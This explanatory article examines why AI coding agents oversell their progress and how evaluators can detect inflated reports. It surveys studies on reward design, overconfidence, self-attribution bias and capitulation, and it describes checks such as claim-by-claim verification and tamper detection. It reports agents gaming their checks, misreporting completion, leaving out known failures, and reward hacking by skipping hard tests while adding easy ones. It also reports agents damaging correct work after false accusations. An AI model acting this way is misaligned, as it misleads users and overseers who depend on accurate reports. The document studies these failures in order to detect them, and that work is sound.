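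He describes a check he set up to stop agents from quitting early. It let them exit only after printing a fixed sentence saying they had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes printed the sentence when it was plainly false. The check rewarded the sentence but could not verify it, much like a grader that gives credit for a claim of success.

He mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. The grader will deduct points if an agent attempts a difficult part and visibly fails, but may not notice if the agent skips that part and says nothing. He guesses that reinforcement learning has rewarded such omissions. In terms of the equation above, the grader has trouble seeing q on such tasks, so the bonus bt decides more of the comparisons. His observation that misleading write-ups sometimes persuade AI reviewers adds some support, because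 the graders used in training may be similar models.

The pattern Greenblatt saw fits this explanation. Overselling was worst on hard tasks that no program could easily check, and he expects much less of it in ordinary software work with a person closely involved. But a model is also more likely to misjudge its own work on difficult tasks, even if its training never rewarded exaggeration. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem was a lack of ability and how much was the wrong aims. He calls his category speculative, describes some of his interpretations as guesses and "psychologizing", and warns that his use of the models is unusual. He also doesn't know how much overselling would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks.

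In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that over the following year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. These predictions concern tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar problems would very likely persist on work where even experts disagree about what is good.

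The predictions run until April 2027. Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests of the later Opus 5 are weak evidence of whether he was right, because those tasks are much easier to check than the ones he had in mind.

### If the reward comes only from tests

Much of this argument depends on a grader reading what the agent writes. For many coding tasks, a developer can calculate the reward by running tests, and the wording of the agent's report doesn't affect the results. In the example above, b would then be zero and the share of upbeat reports would stay at 10%.

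The timing of the final report strengthens this objection. The agent writes the report after finishing the code, so the report can't change the test results. An agent that has just raised the number of passing tests from 80 to 81 gets the same reward whether it writes "tremendous progress" or "one more test passes". On average over many sessions, the reward therefore doesn't favour either wording.

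Messages written during the task are different because the agent reads them later, which can affect what it does. An agent that treats a small gain as a breakthrough might persist where a less optimistic one would give up. If persistence leads to more passing tests, training would reinforce the enthusiasm along with the persistence. But an agent that overrates its progress might also stop too soon and lose points. We can't tell which effect is larger without an experiment.

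An agent can also cater to tests it has not seen. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done as soon as those passed. They didn't tamper with anything or exploit a loophole. Fu reports this from experience training and evaluating such agents and gives no figures. This behavior could explain why an agent overclaims by saying "done" without good grounds, but not why an agent would call passing one more test tremendous.

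So if training is responsible for the tone, a grader that reads prose was probably involved at some stage. This is plausible because developers also train models for conversation, writing and research, where tests are of little use. A model could learn that good news is well received from feedback such as the user ratings behind the GPT-4o update, and then use the same upbeat tone when coding.

A grader that reads the report might also contribute a small part of the reward for coding tasks. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task and favour those that score above the group's average. At one stage of training in *OPD Before RL*, all eight attempts received full marks from the rubric in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could separate the attempts. Similarly, if eight attempts at a coding task all passed the tests,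 even a slight bonus for a pleasing report could decide which attempt training favours.

One could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, rewarding one only for test results and the other also for a judge's rating of its final report. If only the second copy's reports became more enthusiastic about small gains, the judge's reward would be the likely cause.

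### Other explanations

Reward is the only one of these explanations supported by controlled experiments, and those experiments mostly concern claims of success. The evidence that any of these explanations accounts for the tone of progress reports is indirect.

Models may have picked up the upbeat tone from human writing, but imitation alone doesn't explain why an agent would copy project announcements instead of terser writing about code. Training data includes release notes and announcements, which people usually write once something is finished and seldom for partial progress, such as the 81st of 200 tests passing. A model that associates software updates with that style could use it for any update. But the data also includes many commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each change, and these are often as terse as "fix date parser".

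Imitation could still explain why the starting model writes any upbeat reports. In the example, training multiplies the share of upbeat reports that the starting model already writes, so no bonus could raise a share of zero. Imitation might account for the first 10% and reward for the rise to 94%. Comparing one model's reports before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two effects, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

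A second possibility is that developers train assistants to be warm and encouraging, and that this manner becomes exaggeration when the agent describes its own work. The GPT-4o update is only indirect evidence for this, since that model excessively praised users rather than its own work. Friendliness would explain "tremendous" much better than it would explain a false test count. If this explanation is right, the agent should also sound warm when it has made no progress. Greenblatt observes that character training has not been enough to prevent overselling in Anthropic's models, but that doesn't mean the training caused it.

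The context of a session could also make a small gain look large. Suppose an agent has spent an hour on code that won't run, and then a test passes. Its recent transcript is almost all error messages, so the passing test stands out, although 119 other tests still fail. If this is the cause, an agent's enthusiasm should depend much more on how many failures came just before the gain than on how much of the problem it has fixed.

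Overselling is reportedly worst on hard tasks. That fits this explanation, since hard tasks produce long runs of failures, but it fits Greenblatt's hypothesis equally well. He also suspects that models pick up on problems in earlier output and then behave worse. If so, an agent that has already oversold its progress in a session is more likely to do it again.

The effect of context is the easiest of these explanations to test because it doesn't require training a model. A researcher could give an agent the same code and the same improvement of one more passing test, once with thirty failed attempts in the transcript and once with none, and compare the two reports.

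## Does the model know how little it has achieved?

An agent that announces "tremendous progress" after fixing one test in 120 may have overestimated the gain, for example by concluding that the repaired test was the hard one and the rest would follow easily. Or it may have judged the gain correctly and then exaggerated it, and the user can't tell which from the announcement alone.

The two faults need different remedies. An agent that misjudges its work is already reporting what it concluded, so telling it to be honest won't help much. It needs better evidence, such as tests that cover what the user wants. An agent that misreports already has the evidence, and it would leave out the results of further tests too. To fix this, its developers would have to stop rewarding flattering reports.

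When an agent describes a small gain in inflated words, a second question might show whether it misjudged the gain or misreported it. Someone could ask the agent, separately from its report, what share of the failing tests it has fixed and how much work remains. If it answers "under 1%, and nearly all of it", it has judged the gain correctly, and calling it "tremendous" is either misreporting or a habit of style. If it expects to finish in a few minutes, it has probably misjudged the gain. The experiments below mostly concern whether a task succeeded, so they are more relevant to overclaims than to inflated wording.

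### When nothing signals a failure

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested a coding agent on office work. The agent wrote its own scripts to run a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. In one task, it had to supply 40 chairs to one customer within seven days and 30 to another within ten, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A checking program then compared the company's database with the correct result.

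The agent scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On harder ones, with either Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, it first missed the cheapest solution and then began to break the rules. It "almost always reported success" whether its solution was right, mediocre or wrong, though the researchers don't give a count.

One proposed explanation is uneven feedback. The software returns an error at once if a script uses a wrong field name, but it accepts an order that breaks company policy. In one task, the agent had to buy only from American vendors. It ignored the country field and looked for vendors with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. The script ran without an error, so the agent got no sign that its filter was wrong.

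Ivanov and colleagues also suggest that agents learn this mistake in training. An agent trained on coding tasks gets frequent, clear feedback from tests and error messages, so it learns to treat code that runs as a finished task. It then does the same in other work, where code can run without completing the task. This is plausible, but they did not compare agents with different training. In some purchasing tasks, the agent had also looked up the margin and delivery rules correctly and then ignored them. A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain that, because the agent had the information it needed to notice the problem.

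Other experiments support the point about feedback. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools failed made up a value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Almost all of these cases occurred when the tool's response didn't explicitly report the failure and the agents had to infer it. When the response did report the failure, the agents disclosed it honestly. Agents don't always do this, as the earlier case of the invented drug dose shows.

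A false signal of success can mislead an agent too. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop and received a forged confirmation. It declared the task finished without checking the order. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those declarations were wrong. Since the researchers altered the sites to make the tasks harder, the rates should be lower on ordinary websites.

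### Predicted and actual success

Asking a model for the probability of success is a more direct way to study misjudgement. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of hard changes to real software. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success at different stages.

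| Stage | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

(Some of these averages are calculated from the published gaps between predicted and actual success.)

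The reviewers' estimates also did poorly at separating good patches from bad ones. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ordinary reviews scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude.

These reviewers expected far too much success even though they had no work of their own to promote, which is good evidence that they misjudged it. But they could only read the code, not run it, so an agent that has just run its own tests might do better.

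Between the first and last checkpoints, confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop did not help predict the outcome. Claude's average estimate fell below its true success rate before the finished patch raised it again. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, the copy that saw only the assignment gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent would know the exact name of a setting. The copy that saw the patch gave 82%, but the patch failed.

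In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

A model's stated probability of success may differ from whatever guides its behaviour. To check this, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of simulated contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their stated estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined. If lower estimates had guided their decisions,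 they would have declined more contracts.

This is the best evidence that overconfident agents misjudge their abilities rather than just feigning confidence. It isn't conclusive, because training a model to appear capable could raise both its estimates and its willingness to accept work. The contracts also tested forecasts, and an agent might judge its finished work differently.

### Going easy on its own work

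A model could also misjudge its work because it is biased towards what it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this by having models rate the same code or action in different positions in a conversation. In the neutral version, the user presented a patch in a new conversation and asked how correct it was. In the others, the model rated the patch in the message where it wrote it, or in reply to a follow-up question.

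The study tested ten models, and all showed the bias in at least some settings. In the main coding test, ratings from a new conversation separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model answered a follow-up question and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same message. Ratings rose most for broken patches, which are the ones a user most needs the model to catch. In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve code containing a flaw that a planted comment had led it to write.

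Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own earlier message. In the coding tests, it was much weaker if another model had actually written the patch. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

A coding agent writes its final report at the end of the session in which it did the work, which are the conditions that produced this bias. The same model might judge the work more soundly in a new conversation. If so, whether the model knows how little it has achieved depends on which conversation one asks in. But Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges and measured ratings of correctness and risk, so the size of the effect after hours of work is unknown. A new conversation is also not enough on hard tasks, where Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had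 a new conversation and still did little better than chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also compared how models rate their own and each other's patches, using a small sample of 25 cases. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more of the tasks, so both models may partly have been responding to quality. They overestimated the patches' success in every combination, so favouritism can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

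### Evidence that an agent knew

Some agents do have evidence of failure and leave it out of their reports. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested whether agents can keep extending their own code over many steps, and examined a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported completion and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents also reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed, so such a report raises the odds of success by a factor of only 1.4.

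Some of the 52% had no reason to know their work was defective. Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout program that passed every public test but gave floating elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. In many other failures, the session contained evidence of the defect, but the agent explained it away or stopped anyway. Explaining evidence away falls somewhere between misjudging and misreporting. The agent has seen the problem and stated a wrong conclusion, but the transcript may not show whether it believed that conclusion.

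In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the activations of three small coding models as they chose their actions, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those activations whether the task would succeed. The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and in nearly every case it beat predictions based on the probabilities of the words the model produced. The researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were.

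*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) asked a small Qwen model how confident it was of success. The model's stated confidence predicted success at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58. Its uncertainty in choosing its words was a better predictor.

So a model can carry information about its likely failure without reporting it. This doesn't show that the model knows it is likely to fail and conceals it, because a classifier may be detecting signs that the task is difficult, which the model itself never connects with failure.

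### Why an admission proves little

The most familiar argument for misreporting is that agents readily admit shortcomings when questioned. Greenblatt has remarked that models admit their work is incomplete when asked, and Yang and colleagues classified false claims, all of which the agent conceded after a user challenged it. If an agent can name the gap as soon as someone asks, it seems to have known about it when it wrote the report.

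But the agent may have found the gap only because the question made it look again. It may also be deferring to the questioner, and would have admitted a fault even if the work had been perfect. A fair test has to challenge accurate answers as well as wrong ones. When researchers do this, many models concede in both cases. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports what happened when two very small models were challenged on their answers to trivia questions. The models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one about 42% of the time, but corrected a wrong answer only about 13% of the time.

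Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven newer and mostly larger models in a similar way and separated two things that a simple count of concessions mixes up. One is how readily a model concedes at all. The other is how well it distinguishes a justified challenge from an unjustified one, which they measure as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of challenges the model accepts when the user is right, F is the share it accepts when the user is wrong, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one model concedes 90% of the time when the user is right and 80% when the user is wrong. Its d′ is 0.44. Another that concedes 60% and 10% of the time has a d′ of about 1.5. The first model admits more of its real errors, but its admissions are much less informative.

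Only the two GPT-6 models did well at telling good challenges from bad ones. When the user cited a source the model couldn't check, five of the seven models conceded more readily, and four got worse at telling the difference.

Those experiments used questions with short answers. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely accused agents of breaking something after the agents had finished a task correctly or taken over correct work. In the 365 tasks, agents could find evidence supporting the work but not the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for more information. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs.

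Stronger models often damaged work that someone had blamed for a fault, even after finding evidence that supported the work. In one case, someone blamed a valid security certificate. The agent found no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Agents damaged work they had just completed more often than work they had inherited with saved evidence. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own recent work too generously, but an accusation can evidently overcome that bias.

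The wording of a challenge also affects how often models change their answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when given a false counterclaim. An admission in reply to a neutral question is therefore better evidence of what the model knows than one in reply to an angry user.

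Suppose a third of an agent's reports contain an overclaim, and that when challenged it admits to overclaiming in 90% of the false reports and 40% of the accurate ones. Only 53% of its admissions would be correct. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for progress reports. Until someone does, an admission is strongest as evidence when it names a specific gap and the transcript shows that the agent had seen that gap before writing the report.

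### How serious is overconfidence?

People concerned with AI risk disagree about how much misjudgement by AI systems matters in the long run. Those who take it seriously expect developers to rely on AI systems to help design more powerful ones. A system with no hostile aims could sincerely but wrongly report that a new design is safe. Tools for detecting deception might not help, because the system would believe its own report.

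The main objection is that a system capable enough to be dangerous would notice that it kept overestimating itself and correct for it, which looks easy because it only has to lower its estimates. On this view, overconfidence is a minor flaw of today's models, and work on it may be wasted.

People who share the concern reply that very successful people are often poorly calibrated, and that a system can correct itself only where it learns how its predictions turned out. For questions such as whether a new design is safe, that feedback may come late or never. Sceptics accept that predictions will be poor where data is scarce, but they say this is different from being overconfident about everything.

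The experiments partly support each side. Kaddour and colleagues could remove almost all of GPT's average overconfidence with a simple statistical correction, but they needed the true outcomes to fit it, and it couldn't make GPT any better at telling which patches would fail. Hathidara's small model learned to predict failure much better from the results of its own attempts, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85, but this was in text games and a simulated shop, where success was easy to check. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment saw the outcome of every contract they accepted. Some became more cautious and earned more, but after nine contracts all the models still expected to succeed more often than they did.

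## How can an evaluator detect an inflated report?

An evaluator can detect an inflated report without knowing whether the agent misjudged its work or misreported it, since both can produce the same message. The evaluator has to check facts and wording separately. They can usually check a test count against the transcript, but for a word like "tremendous" they have to find out what readers take it to mean and compare that with the actual gain.

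### Checking the facts

To check the facts, the evaluator splits the report into separate claims, looks for the command output that bears on each, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Suppose the agent in the 200-test example had written a longer report:

| Claim in the report | What the transcript contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "81 of 200 tests now pass" | A full test run after the last edit, with 81 passes | Supported |
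| "I ran the full suite twice" | One full run | Contradicted |
| "The remaining failures share one cause" | No command that examines any of the failures | Unsupported |
| "Tremendous progress!" | Nothing that could settle it | Left for the wording test |

The agent has to correct a contradicted claim, but an unsupported claim may be true, so someone needs to check it.

The output also has to support the specific claim in the report. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request), but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. An evaluator who looked only for a successful upload would have marked the claim as supported. In another session, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only one line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms.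 No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean," but the line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, automates this work. It receives the complete report and the conversation and tool output that came before it, but nothing that came afterwards, such as an objection from the user. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with these records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons. Its checks follow the four categories of false claim that the researchers found in users' complaints. The label "unfaithful" covers both contradicted and unsupported claims, so a person still has to separate them.

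For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a plain prompt, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", and let it search the same records. They ran both methods on 419 reports and scored the methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of those reports. If a method did not flag a claim, they counted it as judging the claim faithful. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

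| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful (421 of 463, or 91%), and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags (421 of 484, or 87%). The F1 score combines them:

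F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives FaithDetector 88.91% on unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so it gives both classes equal weight even though faithful claims are far more common. A detector that never flagged a claim would classify 79% of these claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

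FaithDetector's lead of about 13 points is too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49). But the experiment doesn't show that the four categories produced it. The plain prompt didn't ask for a verdict on every claim, and adding that request alone might have narrowed the gap.

The test also left out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve, so the scores apply to claims with a fairly clear answer. All the reports came from SWE-chat, and the researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. For example, one agent said that an installation command had created a file that it normally creates, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file was there.

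A person should reread the flagged claims because a flag can be mistaken. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, provisionally flagged 15 messages as overclaims and overturned two flags on review. One of those two messages had opened by stating that neither requested function was implemented.

To find omissions, the evaluator has to list the failed commands and unfinished requirements in the transcript and look for each in the report, as OverclaimBench did for unread files. Checking the report claim by claim will not find them, because an omission leaves no claim to check.

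### Measuring the wording

FaithDetector checks only factual claims, and Transluce's rubric for overselling does not count enthusiasm alone. The measure of inflated wording described here is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

The measure is based on what the wording leads people to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a model as calibrated if people who read its long texts can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor who reads a clinical note has to forecast the patient's diagnosis. Someone who reads a progress report could estimate how much of the problem the agent has fixed.

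In the 200-test example, the evaluator would remove the numbers from the agent's message, leaving "Tremendous progress! More tests now pass." Readers would learn that an agent had been repairing a program and that the set of tests had not changed. They would then estimate, from 0 to 100%, what share of the tests that failed at the start now pass. The inflation is

inflation = readers' average estimate − true gap closed

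The agent actually closed 1/120 of the gap, or 0.8%. If readers estimate 40% on average, the inflation is about 39 percentage points. A negative result would mean the agent undersold its work.

A control group of other readers would see a neutral sentence with the counts, "One of the 120 tests that failed at the start now passes." They should estimate about 1%. If their estimates are much higher, they have misunderstood the question, and the evaluator has to fix the question before blaming the agent.

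An evaluator can also show a third group only "More tests now pass." These readers have to guess the size of the gain. If they guess 30%, the praise has added only 10 points, and the other 29 come from what readers assume anyway. Those assumptions may well be generous. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read models' explanations generally believed the models to be more accurate than they were.

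*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested how readers respond to spin, meaning news coverage that overstates a treatment's benefits or safety. Each of 900 readers, mostly patients, saw one story, either with the spin or rewritten without it. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the average rating by 1.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of study in the story. For stories about late-stage randomised trials, the average was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without.

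Wording doesn't explain all of this difference. The rewritten stories also contained cautions that some of the originals lacked, such as a warning that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved. In a test of progress reports, the two versions without counts should differ only in the praise.

The trials also suggest roughly how many readers the test would need. Their ratings had standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.8 on the ten-point scale. If readers' estimates of progress had a similar spread, with a standard deviation of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, a test with 150 readers per version would measure the effect of the praise to within about 6 points either way. It could detect an inflation of 39 points but not one of 3.

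The test readers should resemble the agent's users, because experience may reduce the effect of inflated wording. According to *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, an earlier trial by Boutron and others found that spin in the abstracts of cancer studies raised researchers' ratings of a treatment by only 0.71 points. The effect may have been small because the researchers were experienced, or because abstracts contain more data than news stories. A developer who has worked with an agent for a year may have learned to ignore "tremendous", so a test on newcomers would overestimate how much the word misleads that developer.

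### Comparing small and large gains

A single report can't show whether the agent uses stronger words for larger gains. For that, the evaluator needs reports from several points in the work. Suppose readers judged reports from four checkpoints, with these invented results:

| True gap closed | Readers' estimate | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | +39 |
| 10% | 45% | +35 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
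| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The straight line that best fits these four results (by least squares) is approximately

estimate = 39 + 0.50 × true gap closed

With perfectly calibrated reports, the intercept would be 0 and the slope 1. Here the intercept is about 39, so the line predicts that readers would credit the agent with 39% of the job when it had fixed nothing. The slope is about 0.50, so ten more points of real progress raise the readers' estimate by only five. If the slope were 0, readers could learn nothing about the size of the gain from the wording.

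The slope matters more to an experienced user. If an agent's reports always led readers to overestimate gains by 20 points, the slope would be 1, and a user who knew this could subtract 20. If the slope is close to 0, the user can't correct the estimate this way, because reports of small and large gains sound the same.

The average inflation can hide this problem. In the invented results, the average is 18.5 points, although the agent overstates the small gains by much more than that and understates the largest. An agent whose reports always led readers to estimate 40% would have a slope of zero, but its average inflation at these checkpoints would be almost zero because the true values also average about 40%.

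Readers may cause some of the flattening by avoiding the ends of the scale. The evaluator can measure this by fitting the same line to the neutral sentences that give counts. Each reader should see only one checkpoint, since anyone who saw all four could compare them. A real test would also need many sessions, because four points are too few for a reliable line.

### When the test count is a poor measure of progress

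The calculation treats the share of repaired tests as the true amount of progress. It can be wrong in either direction.

"Tremendous" may be fair if the repair that fixed one test also removed an obstacle to fixing many others. The evaluator can check whether the tests that depend on the repaired component now run further before they fail. Letting the agent continue is a stronger check, because if it has removed the main obstacle, many more tests should pass after a few small repairs.

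Someone who knows the code can also rate the progress directly. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to rate from 0 to 100% how much progress a proposed change had made. An evaluator could use such a rating as the true value. If a maintainer judged the repair in the 200-test example to be 30% of the job, a reader's estimate of 40% would be only 10 points too high.

The number of passing tests can also rise without any improvement in the program. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, Miles described using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to build a C compiler. He had told the agent that its "reward signal" was the number of passing tests divided by the total number. After early success, the agent began to mark difficult tests "skip" and add new ones that it could pass. It then reported that 341 of 348 tests passed and called this "an excellent result from a from-scratch C compiler".

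The count was accurate, because the seven skipped tests were still part of the total. But each easy test the agent added made them a smaller share of that total, and by Miles's account the compiler had stopped improving. He told the agent to check how the numerator and denominator had changed over the last few hours, and then to look at the list of skipped tests. The agent admitted that it had been gaming the signal. This admission is better evidence than most, because the agent had listed the seven failures before Miles challenged it. When Miles asked what they would do next, the agent proposed adding no new tests until the skip list was empty, then fixed the bugs.

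The same trick would work in the 200-test example. An agent that added 200 easy tests could report that 281 of 400 tests pass (70%), and one that deleted 100 of the failing tests could report 81 of 100 (81%). In both cases, the agent would have repaired only 1 of the original 120 failures.

To keep the agent from changing the tests to get a better result, the evaluator should save a copy of them before the work starts, keep it where the agent can't edit it, and run it on the finished program. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a check for tampering that looks for deleted assertions, added skip markers, and code that passes the agent's version of the tests but fails the originals. The evaluator should also count the tests that used to pass and now fail, because the measure of the gap closed doesn't include them.

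Some tests do need to change. Miles had meant to forbid changes, but Gemini persuaded him that early tests would contain mistakes. OpenAI has said that tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict because they check for one particular solution. A count based on such tests can understate an agent's progress. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose changes to the tests and have a person approve them before they affect the count.

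Code that passes its tests may still not be usable. For METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most of them had problems with documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task.

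If the agent had called one of those four solutions "complete", the test count would not have revealed the inflation, even though about a third of the work remained. That estimate is very rough because it comes from four solutions and from reviewers who did not maintain the projects.

METR's larger 2026 study had four real maintainers review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some rejections were about code quality, but in other cases the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

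Maintainers also disagree with past decisions about human work. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by the human rate, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rate was still 24.2 percentage points lower than their test score on average. Maintainers were less severe when they rated progress than when they decided whether to accept a change, and they rated the human-written changes as about 90% of the way to acceptance.

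The test score also made the models look capable of much longer tasks. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's estimates of how long a task takes a human if Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds at it half the time. The estimated length was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did, though METR considers these figures less stable than its main result.

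Unlike a human developer, the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't pass review. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Tests can also miss the agent's work entirely. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java programs, but only 27.0% in Python programs. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines. In such a case, an agent could truthfully report that every test passed, but this would not show whether the new code works.

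Tests that the agent adds may not fill this gap. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program, compared with 26% of other developers' changes. Mocks are often useful, but a program can pass a test with a mock and fail with the real component, as the plugin that froze at startup did.

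An evaluator can catch many of these problems by checking which changed lines the tests run and by having a maintainer review a sample of the work. The evaluator could then use the maintainer's estimate of the remaining work, instead of the test count, as the true value.

"Tremendous" may have referred to the agent's effort, since an hour spent tracing an obscure bug can be impressive even if it fixes only one test. The evaluator can ask one group of readers how difficult the work was and another how much of the problem the agent has fixed. If the praise raises only the estimates of difficulty, it has not misled anyone about progress. If it also raises the estimates of progress, the report is misleading whatever the agent meant. Praise for effort can be inflated too, and an evaluator could check it against the estimates METR's maintainers gave of how long each change would have taken them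 to write from scratch.

### Can a language model do the judging?

People are too slow and expensive to check every report, so most evaluators will want to use an LLM judge. Advani tested such judges on the customer-service runs in which agents had falsely reported success. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read conversations and tool outputs and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

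The judges could barely tell false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Sonnet 4.5 got this score when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and it scored 0.58 with the message included. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which even the agents had not seen. The judges had much of the information they needed but did not use it well.

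Confident language seems to have been part of the reason. Three of the judges scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted failure. Some difference is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. To isolate the effect of the wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite closing messages that admitted failure as confident reports of success and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%).

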